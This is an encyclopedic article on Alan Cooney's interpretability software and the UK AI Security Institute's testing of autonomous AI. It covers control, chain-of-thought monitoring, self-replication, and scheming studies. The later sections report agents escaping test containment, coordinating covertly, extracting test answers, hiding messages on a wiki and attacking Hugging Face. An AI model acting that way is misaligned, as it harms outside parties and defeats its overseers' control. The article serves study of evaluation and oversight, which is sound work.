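# Alan Cooney and the measurement of autonomous AI capabilities at the UK AI Security Institute

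## Alan Cooney's career and interpretability software

Alan Cooney is a researcher who led the Autonomous Systems team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. His team measured what AI systems can do without human help and the risks that follow. Before that, he worked in investment consulting and at a start-up, and wrote open-source software for studying the internal workings of language models.

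The AI Security Institute (AISI) goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". That November he announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the institute is part of, announced its current name on 14 February 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards defence uses of AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes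 a mandate that narrowed from AI safety in general to national security. The institute's research agenda still includes risks from autonomous systems, alongside cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks and crime.

The institute's main tool is the evaluation, a set of scored tasks that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Tests of autonomy usually involve an agent, which is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, and takes many steps towards a goal. Autonomous capability is the ability to complete long or complex tasks without human help. It was already a standard subject of evaluations by the time of *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a survey of the first such government institutes. Propensity is how likely a model is to do something it is able to do. If an agent can pass a programming test by tampering with the scoring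 script, and does so in one run out of fifty, its propensity to tamper in that setting is about 2%.

### From investment consulting to MATS

Little is public about Cooney's early career, and most of it comes from one short biography that conferences and research programmes reuse with small changes. Versions appear on the OECD's *Alan Cooney* page, for a 2024 event, and on MATS's *Alan Cooney* page. According to both, he was an investment consultant and then founded a company, Skyhook, which was acquired in 2023. Neither page names the buyer or explains what Skyhook did. Because their wording is nearly the same, they count as a single account, presumably his own.

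Cooney entered AI safety through the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which gives newcomers seminars and a research project under an experienced mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran MATS at the time, as shown in the 2022 call for applications, *SERI MATS Program*, which is why the OECD biography describes it as Stanford's programme. Cooney's mentor was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had worked at Anthropic and later joined Google DeepMind.

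MATS lists Cooney in its autumn 2022 cohort. His page also describes the summer 2022 cohort, with its 31 scholars and seven mentors, but this is stock text that also appears on the MATS page for Dane Sherburn, another autumn scholar, who had a different mentor. The code repository for Cooney's earliest software, a visualisation library, dates from 5 November 2022, which also fits autumn. So he had started on interpretability before the sale of Skyhook.

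### TransformerLens and CircuitsVis

Training adjusts a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover the procedure that those weights carry out, which nobody wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a very ambitious goal, a complete specification of the network's computation that could be "as explicit as pseudocode", meaning an outline of a program that a person could read.

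Interpretability software analyzes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. A GPT-type model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds another vector to it. The layer's attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into a score for every possible next token.

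TransformerLens is a Python library for reading and changing those vectors. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic, frustrated that there was very little open software for studying models' internals compared with software for using or training them. One command runs a model on a text and stores every activation. Researchers can also attach a function at a chosen point in the network to edit, remove or replace the activations there as the model runs.

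The second ability is more important because it allows experiments. In activation patching, for example, a researcher gives a model two prompts, one asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one asking the same about the Colosseum, and stores the activations from both. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was carrying information about the landmark. If the answer stays the same, the information probably travelled by another route. By mid-2026, TransformerLens supported activation patching, among other things, on more than 9,000 open models.

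Cooney's recorded contributions to TransformerLens are to its engineering. The release notes on the *Transformer-lens* page of Safety, a software-security company, credit him in version 1.0.0 with an update to the release tooling and a development container, which gives every programmer on a project the same working environment. In version 1.1.0 he made the project's version numbering clearer. According to later notes on the page, version 1.12.0 consists entirely of his clean-up of the project's configuration. This kind of work makes a research library usable by people outside the project, and is separate from the methods the library implements.

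Cooney is a contributor to TransformerLens. Other people have been its maintainers, who decide which changes go in. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page lists Bloom as a former maintainer; he too now works at AISI, as Head of Model Transparency. Bryce Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he took over in April 2024 at Bloom's suggestion. By mid-2026, Meyer shared the role with Jonah Larson.

CircuitsVis is much more Cooney's own work. The citation in its entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists Cooney and Nanda as the authors and 2023 as the year. It appears as "Alan Cooney's CircuitsVis library" in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the tutorial that introduces new users to the larger TransformerLens library.

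CircuitsVis displays a model's activations inside the notebook where the researcher is already working. An attention head produces a table of weights that record how strongly each token draws on each other token. GPT-2 Small, the usual practice model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a passage of 100 tokens yields 144 tables of 100 by 100. These contain too many numbers to read directly, so CircuitsVis shows them as visual patterns. A simpler component takes a list of tokens and a list of values and colours each token by its value, which is often enough to see what a part of the network responds to.

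Cooney based CircuitsVis on PySvelte, a library Anthropic had already released for the same purpose. A developer who had worked on a copy of PySvelte complained on GitHub that the public version was unmaintained, offered only one visualisation, and needed a compilation step that made it hard to install in hosted notebooks such as Google's Colab. CircuitsVis installs with one command and works from either Python or JavaScript. By March 2025 it had 235 stars on GitHub, which is modest for general software but respectable for such a specialised tool.

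### The sparse autoencoder library

The numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. This apparently happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction that ideally has one meaning, such as "this text is in French".

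Cooney's library for training these networks is called sparse_autoencoder. It is largely his own work. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ai-safety-foundation / sparse_autoencoder issue stats* attribute 92 of its 120 pull requests (proposed code changes) to him and list no other maintainer. By default, the library follows *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in which Anthropic researchers applied the method to a small language model. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder* documentation, the library streams text from a public dataset, splits it into tokens and shuffles it, runs a model over it with TransformerLens, stores the activations in memory or on disk, and trains the autoencoder on them.

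The autoencoder has two halves. Write x for the activation vector and f for the list of feature activations, which are the strengths with which each dictionary entry is present. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

where E is a matrix with one row per feature, b and c are vectors of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

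x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus the offset b. The encoder subtracts the same b that the decoder adds back, and for this reason the documentation calls it a tied bias. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to the total feature activation multiplied by λ, a coefficient the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the network could reconstruct well while using hundreds of features at once, which would be no easier to read than the original vector.

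The penalty can give a slightly wrong reconstruction a lower loss than an exact one. Suppose there are two features, at right angles to each other and each of length 1, with no offset, and the input is (2, 1). Activations of 2 and 1 reconstruct the input exactly, so the error is zero. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3, and the loss is 0.30. Lowering both activations by 0.05, to 1.95 and 0.95, raises the error to 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 but reduces the penalty to 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29, so the loss falls to 0.295.

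It is also the best answer available with these two features. For a feature whose true strength is a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2 as long as that is positive. Every remaining activation is therefore too low by λ/2, here 0.05, and any feature weaker than that is set to zero. Researchers want to remove these faint features, but shrinking the others is a side effect. The shrinkage is proportionally larger for weaker features (5% for the activation of 1 against 2.5% for the activation of 2), so the activations have a known downward bias when used as measurements.

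The same example shows why the library fixes every column of D at length 1. If the columns could grow to length 10, activations of 0.2 and 0.1 would reconstruct the input perfectly with a penalty of 0.03. Even longer columns would reduce the penalty further, and it would soon have no practical effect.

A third feature pointing along (2, 1) could reconstruct the input alone with an activation of about 2.24. The loss would be 0.224, lower than for either answer above. So if two separate things often occur together in a model's activations, training may produce a single dictionary entry for the pair. The loss measures how accurately and sparsely the dictionary reconstructs the activations. It doesn't measure whether the entries are the units the model computes with, so researchers have to check that another way, for instance by changing a feature and watching what the model does.

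Training can also produce dead features, whose activation is zero on every input. Because ReLU is flat below zero, small changes to a dead feature's weights don't affect the loss, so training has no signal for reviving it. A dictionary of 4,096 features with 3,000 dead ones has only 1,096 that work. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a remedy called resampling. The training program periodically looks for features that have not fired over many thousands of steps. It then samples inputs with probability proportional to the square of the loss on each, which favors those the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and points each dead feature in the direction of one of them. Cooney's library includes a resampler of this sort, along with a modified version of Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and the program has to reset these for a resampled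 feature because they were computed for its old weights.

The library seems to have been active only briefly. Ecosyste.ms recorded no pull requests in the year before its count, and an older introduction to TransformerLens, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens* entry, already recommends Bloom's SAELens for training sparse autoencoders instead.

### Head of Autonomous Systems

By 2024 Cooney was Head of Autonomous Systems at AISI, the title under which the OECD listed him as a speaker. His team assessed the capabilities and risks of models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The job moved him from interpretability to evaluation. Interpretability researchers study the mechanisms inside a model, whereas evaluators give the whole system a task and record what it does, which they can do without understanding those mechanisms.

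His title later expanded to Head of Autonomous Systems & Control, according to the AI Security Institute's *Alan Cooney* page as of February 2026. Control here means methods for using a model safely even if it works against its operators, such as having a separate system monitor its actions.

It is uncertain whether he still holds that post. In May 2026, MATS's mentor profile *Alan Cooney* described him as an AISI researcher focused on control and monitoring. The biography underneath still lists him as leading Autonomous Systems, but it also uses the institute's old name, so it is poor evidence of his role in 2026.

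Meanwhile, the Autonomous Systems team had become part of a joint team that also covered cybersecurity, probably between May 2025 and April 2026. In May 2025 techUK (2025), a trade association, still described an Autonomous Systems work stream. By April 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) was publishing blog posts under the heading "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", and it has also advertised for recruits to a Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team (CAST). *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* lists CAST's subjects as cybersecurity, autonomy, and AI research and development, but does not name its head. Cooney may have gone on to lead the joint team or moved to control work, and the MATS profile fits the second possibility a little better.

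The pairing makes practical sense because a network intrusion requires many dependent steps, from finding a way in to moving between machines. An agent that loses track of its goal halfway will fail, even with extensive knowledge of software vulnerabilities.

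## Why autonomy matters for risk

Cooney's team was set up on the view that an AI system becomes more dangerous as it gets better at acting alone. Cooney has said very little about this in public, so this section takes the argument mostly from two papers he signed and from what the institute published while he led the team.

### What Cooney has said and signed

The only public discussion Cooney is known to have joined was a panel on AI agents at an OECD conference on AI and work on 13 December 2024. The OECD's programme (2024) lists him alongside Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Jesse Dunietz of the US standards agency NIST, among others. The organisers warned in the OECD's announcement of the session, *Agentic AI* (2024), that agents might displace workers or take actions nobody wanted, but this isn't evidence of Cooney's own opinion. The OECD recommended the recording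 of the session in a review of its year, *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*, but does not seem to have published a transcript.

The two papers date from 2025. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, describes tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves. Its abstract opens by stating that uncontrolled self-replication "could be a major safety risk". Cooney is the last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

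The other, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), is a position paper by 41 authors, including Cooney and his former mentor Neel Nanda. They give their views as individuals, not necessarily those of their employers. This makes the paper the closest thing to a personal statement by Cooney, though with 41 authors it's unclear which parts he cares about most.

The paper is about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It proposes using a second, automated system to read those steps and flag signs of an intention to misbehave, so that the operator can block the action or look more closely. Its main claim is that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model has to do some of its reasoning in text, and that by default people can understand the text.

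The worst things an agent might do alone, such as exfiltrating its own weights undetected, probably take long planning, and some of that planning should appear in the text it writes. This is because nearly all advanced language models are transformers. While a transformer produces one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a network with 60 layers that can each do one step of a calculation can do at most 60 steps in a row. A calculation with 600 dependent steps needs at least ten such passes, and only the text written so far can carry a late layer's result back to the first layer. On easier tasks, a model may still think aloud out of habit. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" before they cheated.

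This shows that some reasoning must pass through the text, but the incriminating part might still be left out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique by other AISI researchers, describes experiments in which a model received a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint often changed the answer, but the chain of thought mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. A model can probably use such a hint without much written reasoning, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on models' habit of writing out their reasoning than against the argument that they sometimes have to.

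Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity fragile. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model's written reasoning may drift away from readable English. If training penalises bad-looking reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out of the text. Some experimental models reason in vectors instead of text. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how readable each model's reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

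### The institute's argument

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* defines the risk from autonomous systems as misuse "escalating out of control", or systems taking harmful action "without meaningful human oversight". The definition covers a criminal who releases an agent against one company and then can't stop it attacking others. It also covers an agent on a legitimate job that deletes a hospital's records because nobody was checking its work.

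The institute doesn't number its premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI models are gaining the ability to act without human help.
2. Some of the things they could then do would cause severe harm or weaken people's control over them.
3. Oversight may not keep pace, and neither may alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what people intend.
4. Researchers should therefore measure the dangerous abilities before they matter.

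There is good evidence that models are gaining the ability to act alone. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight in 21 months. It is much harder to know whether oversight will keep pace. The agenda sets the condition that advanced systems "either do not attempt to cause catastrophic events or are unable to", but makes no forecast about oversight.

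In a post introducing *RepliBench*, its set of self-replication tests, the AI Security Institute observed that companies and governments were starting to recognise replication as a potential risk, but few people had tested for it. Measuring early matters partly because safeguards take time to build. A test that detects the risk only when an agent can already do the whole task leaves no time to build them, so the team tested smaller component skills.

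### Two ways an error could become hard to reverse

Of the several dangers the agenda covers, automated AI research and self-replication bear most directly on whether people could undo a mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In that loop, automated research mostly makes errors harder to notice and judge, while self-replication makes it harder to intervene once someone has noticed them.

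When AI systems do AI research, each improvement can speed up the next. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) start from this feedback loop in their interviews with 25 leading researchers, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Faster progress leaves less time for checking, and models can also pass flaws on to their successors. Suppose a company's model writes the training data and safety tests for its successor, which then does the same for the next model. If the original model has a habit of gaming its tests, that habit can pass into later models and into the tests meant to catch it. A company that discovers this three generations later may have to discard all three models. AISI also planned to study research sabotage, in which a model spoils the alignment research people rely on it to do.

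In 2024 a group of international scientists suggested a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. Someone who has to approve 500 code changes in an eight-hour day has just under a minute for each. Automation could also improve oversight. AI tools can check far more code than people can, and programmers already use high-level languages to build software they could never follow instruction by instruction.

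The institute uses "self-replication" to mean that an AI system makes copies of itself that can go on copying themselves across the internet. An operator can normally stop an agent by shutting down the machine it runs on, but that doesn't work once copies are on rented or hijacked machines in a dozen countries.

How far a self-replicating AI spreads depends, as in an epidemic, on the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If ten copies each make an average of 0.8 more, and so on, the population dies out after about 50 copies in total. If the average is 1.2, there are about 380 copies in the twentieth generation alone, and the population keeps growing. A modest gain in ability can therefore be enough to make the population grow instead of dying out. This simple model doesn't measure damage, which depends on what the copies do besides replicate. A copy that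 only earns enough to pay its hosting bill is mostly a nuisance.

### What researchers expected in 2024

AISI paid for an early study of how close automated research was. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for the research group Epoch AI and published the results that August in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All eight thought that engineering work, such as writing and debugging code, would drive automation over the following five years, but they disagreed about how soon AI could do this work.

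Two expected that within five years agents would implement whole experiments from a description in ordinary English, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four fell in between.

Owen also showed them sample tasks from evaluations then under development. One was to replace a model's attention mechanism with a variant that uses less compute, retrain the model and measure the result. Six of the eight thought that an AI able to do such tasks alone would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours, but six also doubted that AI would be able to do them soon. Estimates of the time saved varied widely, with one participant putting it at 60% of working time and another at hours or days in a project lasting months.

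The gap matters a great deal for the feedback loop. If AI does 60% of the work instantly, the remaining 40% still takes as long as before, so the project goes 2.5 times as fast. If it saves two days out of 60, the speed-up is about 3%. The larger figure assumes that researchers never wait for computing power, but some participants thought they would.

The interviewees listed reliability and open-ended planning among the things AI still lacked. One worried that when an agent reported that a method had failed, nobody could tell whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake.

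The pessimistic forecasts now look wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), an investigation by the evaluation group METR found that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to communicate. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week and developed a general method for extracting the answer to any task in the test. The agents did this open-ended technical research without human direction. Designing a better AI model is different work, but it requires many of the same skills.

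### Capability and propensity

Summerfield and colleagues use the example of shutdown to show that a model can have a propensity without the matching capability, or the reverse. A model might tend to resist being switched off but be unable to identify the commands that would prevent it, or be able to identify them but never use them, and a system is most worrying when it has both the propensity and the capability.

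Propensity is much harder to measure than capability, especially when it is low. Suppose a model is able to steal its own weights and tries to in one run out of 10,000. Evaluators who watch 500 runs have about a 5% chance of seeing an attempt. Over a million runs in ordinary use, the model would try about 100 times. AISI's agenda calls for new techniques to detect such rare behaviour. Capability is an easier starting point because the evaluator can tell the model to try. If the model fails despite serious efforts to help it succeed, its propensity matters less for now.

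In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues doubted that researchers had good evidence of propensity. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects looked successful until the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Some scheming experiments have a similar weakness. In one, the researchers told a model that nothing mattered except its goal and then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that does so may just be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better controls and fewer anecdotes because, they said, they took the risk seriously.

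The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because the agents targeted a real company without authorisation. AISI had a smaller incident in 2026, when agents it was testing took unauthorised actions online, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Still, these agents were being tested on hacking, and it is uncertain how often agents doing office work would behave this way.

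Experts also disagree about where such behaviour leads. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist and another signatory of the monitorability paper, announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He reported "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat and its details" for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. He contrasted this with the use of AI to make biological weapons, where developers agree on the details of the threat and have safeguards in place, so AISI can concentrate on trying to break them. When the institute began its research on control, no developer had defences against its own models, so researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems, which shows that they think the risk worth some expense but doesn't settle how likely it is.

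Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is among the more worried. She felt that the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway from the test-gaming of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. There is no agreed scale for that distance, so her estimate is best read as a sign of how alarmed she was.

### The objection to "rogue" agents

Some critics accept that these incidents are serious but object to how people describe them. Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) advises reporters on how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines. "Rogue" suggests a rebellion and draws attention away from the people who built the agents and failed to contain them. In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over an old wiki and used it as a message board, and Moody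 notes that the company seems to have known for months before it disclosed anything.

Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends describing agents in human-like terms because doing so helps predict what they do. During the attack, some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group, and others argued or refused to cooperate. This would be less surprising to someone who thinks of them as roughly human-like than to someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs. Goedecke says such descriptions needn't involve any claim about inner experience, just as people say that Amazon "wants" something without believing that a company has feelings. Moody also concedes that some of what the agents did is hard to describe in other terms.

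The risk from autonomous AI does not depend on its motives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get answers to a test, and their lack of malice made the attack no less harmful to the company. AISI's definition of loss of control includes harmful action and missing oversight, but not motive. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts something they depend on. By their definition, this can happen with systems far below superintelligence and has been possible for a long time. That makes loss of control sound less like science fiction, but the definition is too broad to be much help in judging how likely a severe and lasting loss of control is.

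## How the team turns a risk into tests

A risk as broad as loss of control is hard to test for. The AI Security Institute's research agenda of May 2025 describes how the Autonomous Systems team turns such a risk into specific tests. The team maps how harm could occur, breaks the dangerous capability into smaller ones, builds tasks to test those, and runs the tasks on new models. The agenda doesn't show which ideas were Cooney's, and it gives few details, partly because the institute considers some of its methods too sensitive to publish.

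In a harmless invented example, an agent has to build a website for a small shop, publish it, and maintain it for a month.

### Mapping how harm could happen

The team borrows two techniques from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back to its causes. Suppose the accident is that customers can't open the shop's website. The analyst writes this at the top and lists the possible causes underneath: the server stops, the shop's claim to its web address lapses, or a faulty update goes live. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an "OR" gate. A faulty update goes live only if the agent makes an error and the automatic checks miss it, so an "AND" gate joins those two causes. If 10% of updates contain an error and the checks miss 20% of errors, 2% of updates will break the site.

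Fault trees are less good at finding accidents in which every part works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers these accidents, which Leveson describes in the *STPA Handbook* as unsafe interactions of components, "none of which may have failed".

An STPA analyst treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, its current picture of what the process is doing. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disables the thrusters in mid-air because its process model wrongly shows the craft on the ground. The software works as designed, and the same command would be fine after landing. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) divides the analyst's job into four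 steps: deciding which losses to prevent, drawing the control structure, looking for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and working out how the controller might come to give them.

Something similar could happen to the shop. The agent updates the prices at midnight and reports success. The hosting company's security software then detects the changed files and restores the old version, as it should. The owner, relying on the agent's report, announces a sale that customers can't find. Nothing has broken, so an analyst who listed only broken parts would miss this problem.

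Neither technique guarantees a complete list, since analysts can include only what somebody has thought of. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which AISI staff co-wrote, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) address this by treating completeness as a claim that needs its own evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The paper also suggests starting with the easiest ways to cause harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

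The team also studied oversight of AI systems, since the danger from an ability depends partly on the restrictions and checks around the agent.

### Breaking a capability into parts

The team arranges the sub-capabilities of each dangerous capability in a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points connected by arrows. Each arrow runs from a capability to something it requires. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the same point, so no skill can require itself and every chain of requirements ends.

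For the shop, arrows run from "run a website" to "build", "publish" and "maintain". Publishing and maintaining both require the agent to use a hosting company's control panel, so both have arrows to that skill. The skill appears only once on the graph, so evaluators can see that a weakness there would affect both branches. An arrow means "requires", not "comes after". The agent maintains the site after publishing it, but it could be good at maintenance and hopeless at publishing.

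Deciding how finely to divide a capability takes judgement. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a similar procedure and suggests smaller steps when a task is so hard that current models never succeed. An agent could score zero on maintenance because it finds every fault but can't repair any, or because it never looks for faults. Separate tests of finding and repairing would distinguish the two.

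### Building and running the tasks

The tasks often use mock infrastructure, such as fake websites, networks and APIs (interfaces that programs use to send each other requests). For the shop, evaluators could write an imitation of a hosting company's control panel that accepts the usual commands and returns the usual errors, but takes no money and puts nothing online. They could then simulate a month in an hour, introduce the same fault in every run, and have a program check whether the page loads again. Simulation also protects outsiders from incidents like the one in 2026, when agents acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, by the AI Security Institute's count.

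The drawback is that these tests are less realistic. The imitation panel may lack the identity check that would stop an agent on the real one, or the help page that would help it recover. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI accepted that it has to use stand-ins for abilities too dangerous to test directly, and that it then needs evidence from experts that the stand-ins are appropriate. It left open whether to concentrate on narrow tasks or on larger, more realistic ones.

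The team runs its tasks on advanced models before and after release. Results from before release can still influence the developer's safeguards. Later tests provide a baseline for the next model and can catch changes, such as a developer connecting a model to web search. Time before release is short, so AISI planned to begin with automated tests lasting a few days and follow with slower manual work if they found something concerning. The weakness of this plan is that if the automated tests miss a problem, nobody starts the manual work.

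### From the parts to the whole

Suppose the agent succeeds at building the website in 90% of runs, at publishing it in 60%, and at maintaining it in 5%. If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another no more or less likely, the chance of completing the whole task is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

In practice the steps probably aren't independent. An agent that happens to choose simple, familiar software may do well at every step in that run. The three success rates alone therefore only narrow the success rate for the whole task to between 0 and 5%. It would be 5% if the agent also built and published the site in every run in which it could maintain it, and 0 if the only designs it could maintain were ones it couldn't publish.

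*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a hidden factor determines at the start whether all of an agent's attempts will succeed or all will fail. If the factor is favourable 10% of the time, the agent passes each of two steps in 10% of tests. Multiplying those rates gives a 1% chance of passing both steps, but the true chance is 10%, because the agent passes both whenever the factor is favourable.

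Retries can matter even more. If the shop's agent gets ten independent tries at the whole task, starting afresh each time, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.973¹⁰, or about 24%. If it keeps finished work and can try each step ten times, building and publishing become almost certain, so its overall chance of success is close to its chance of managing the maintenance in ten tries, which is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes that the agent can tell when it has failed, because an agent that publishes a blank page and reports success won't try again.

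The agent may also have another way to complete the task. Suppose a hosting company sells a package that includes maintenance, and the agent sets it up correctly in 40% of runs. The whole task then succeeds 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time, even though the agent is no better at maintenance.

Failing at one step is good evidence that an agent can't do the whole task only if the step is necessary. Given the same number of tries, an agent can't complete a task more often than it completes a step the task depends on. If it can't maintain a site and nothing can replace maintenance, it can't do the job, however well it builds and publishes. Goemans and colleagues add that the test must represent the real activity.

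Success on every step, tested separately, is weaker evidence that an agent can do the whole task. If a task has ten independent steps and the agent has a 90% chance of success on each, it completes the task only about 35% of the time. The agent also has to choose the steps itself, carry information from one to the next, and deal with the results of its earlier work. For example, evaluators may test maintenance on a tidy site they have prepared, but in real use the agent would have to maintain whatever it had built.

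Estimates from separate steps can also be too low. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that a milestone-based method underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. So the whole task is worth testing too, where that is safe and affordable.

However, the whole-task test is a poor way to track progress while success is rare. At a 2.7% success rate, there is a 58% chance that a set of 20 runs would contain no successes. If the next model could publish in 90% of runs instead of 60%, the chance of completing the whole task would rise only to about 4%, which would be hard to detect in another 20 runs. On the publishing test, the expected number of successes in 20 runs would rise from 12 to 18.

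### Elicitation

All of this assumes the test gave the model a fair chance. Suppose the shop's agent has a command line but no browser. It can't see that its menu covers the whole page, so it fails. With a browser, the same model might pass. Elicitation is work on prompts, tools and training to get a model's best performance. A weak set-up understates what a determined user could get the model to do.

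A separate AISI team worked on elicitation for autonomy and other risks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists techniques such as prompting the model to divide up a task, giving it tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Researchers following its checklist set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious breakdowns, and report what didn't work.

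Reviewers encountered the problem of weak set-ups when they examined Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The model's failures on the tests were useful evidence, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that a model could also fail because it lacked persistence or used its tools badly. One such weakness could explain many failures, so the reviewers did not count the results as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

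As part of the set-up, evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use, and long tasks are the most likely to reach the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports the effect on cybersecurity tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance on tasks that take about four hours. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

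The gain depends on feedback as well as tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the models in AISI's cyber tests learned whether they had solved the task, which helps an agent decide whether to keep going. Someone running a website gets similar feedback by loading the page, but in many jobs the feedback is less clear. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

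Elicitation can also overstate ability. If evaluators refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the prompts may work well only on those tasks. AISI therefore develops its prompts on one set of tasks and tests models on another.

### Few tasks and few runs

Even with a good set-up, chance has a large effect on small samples. A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *HiBayES*), so evaluators often have fewer than 20 results. The shop agent's 5% for maintenance might be one success in 20 runs, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25%. If the other two rates are exactly right and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole task could be anything from 0.07% to 13%.

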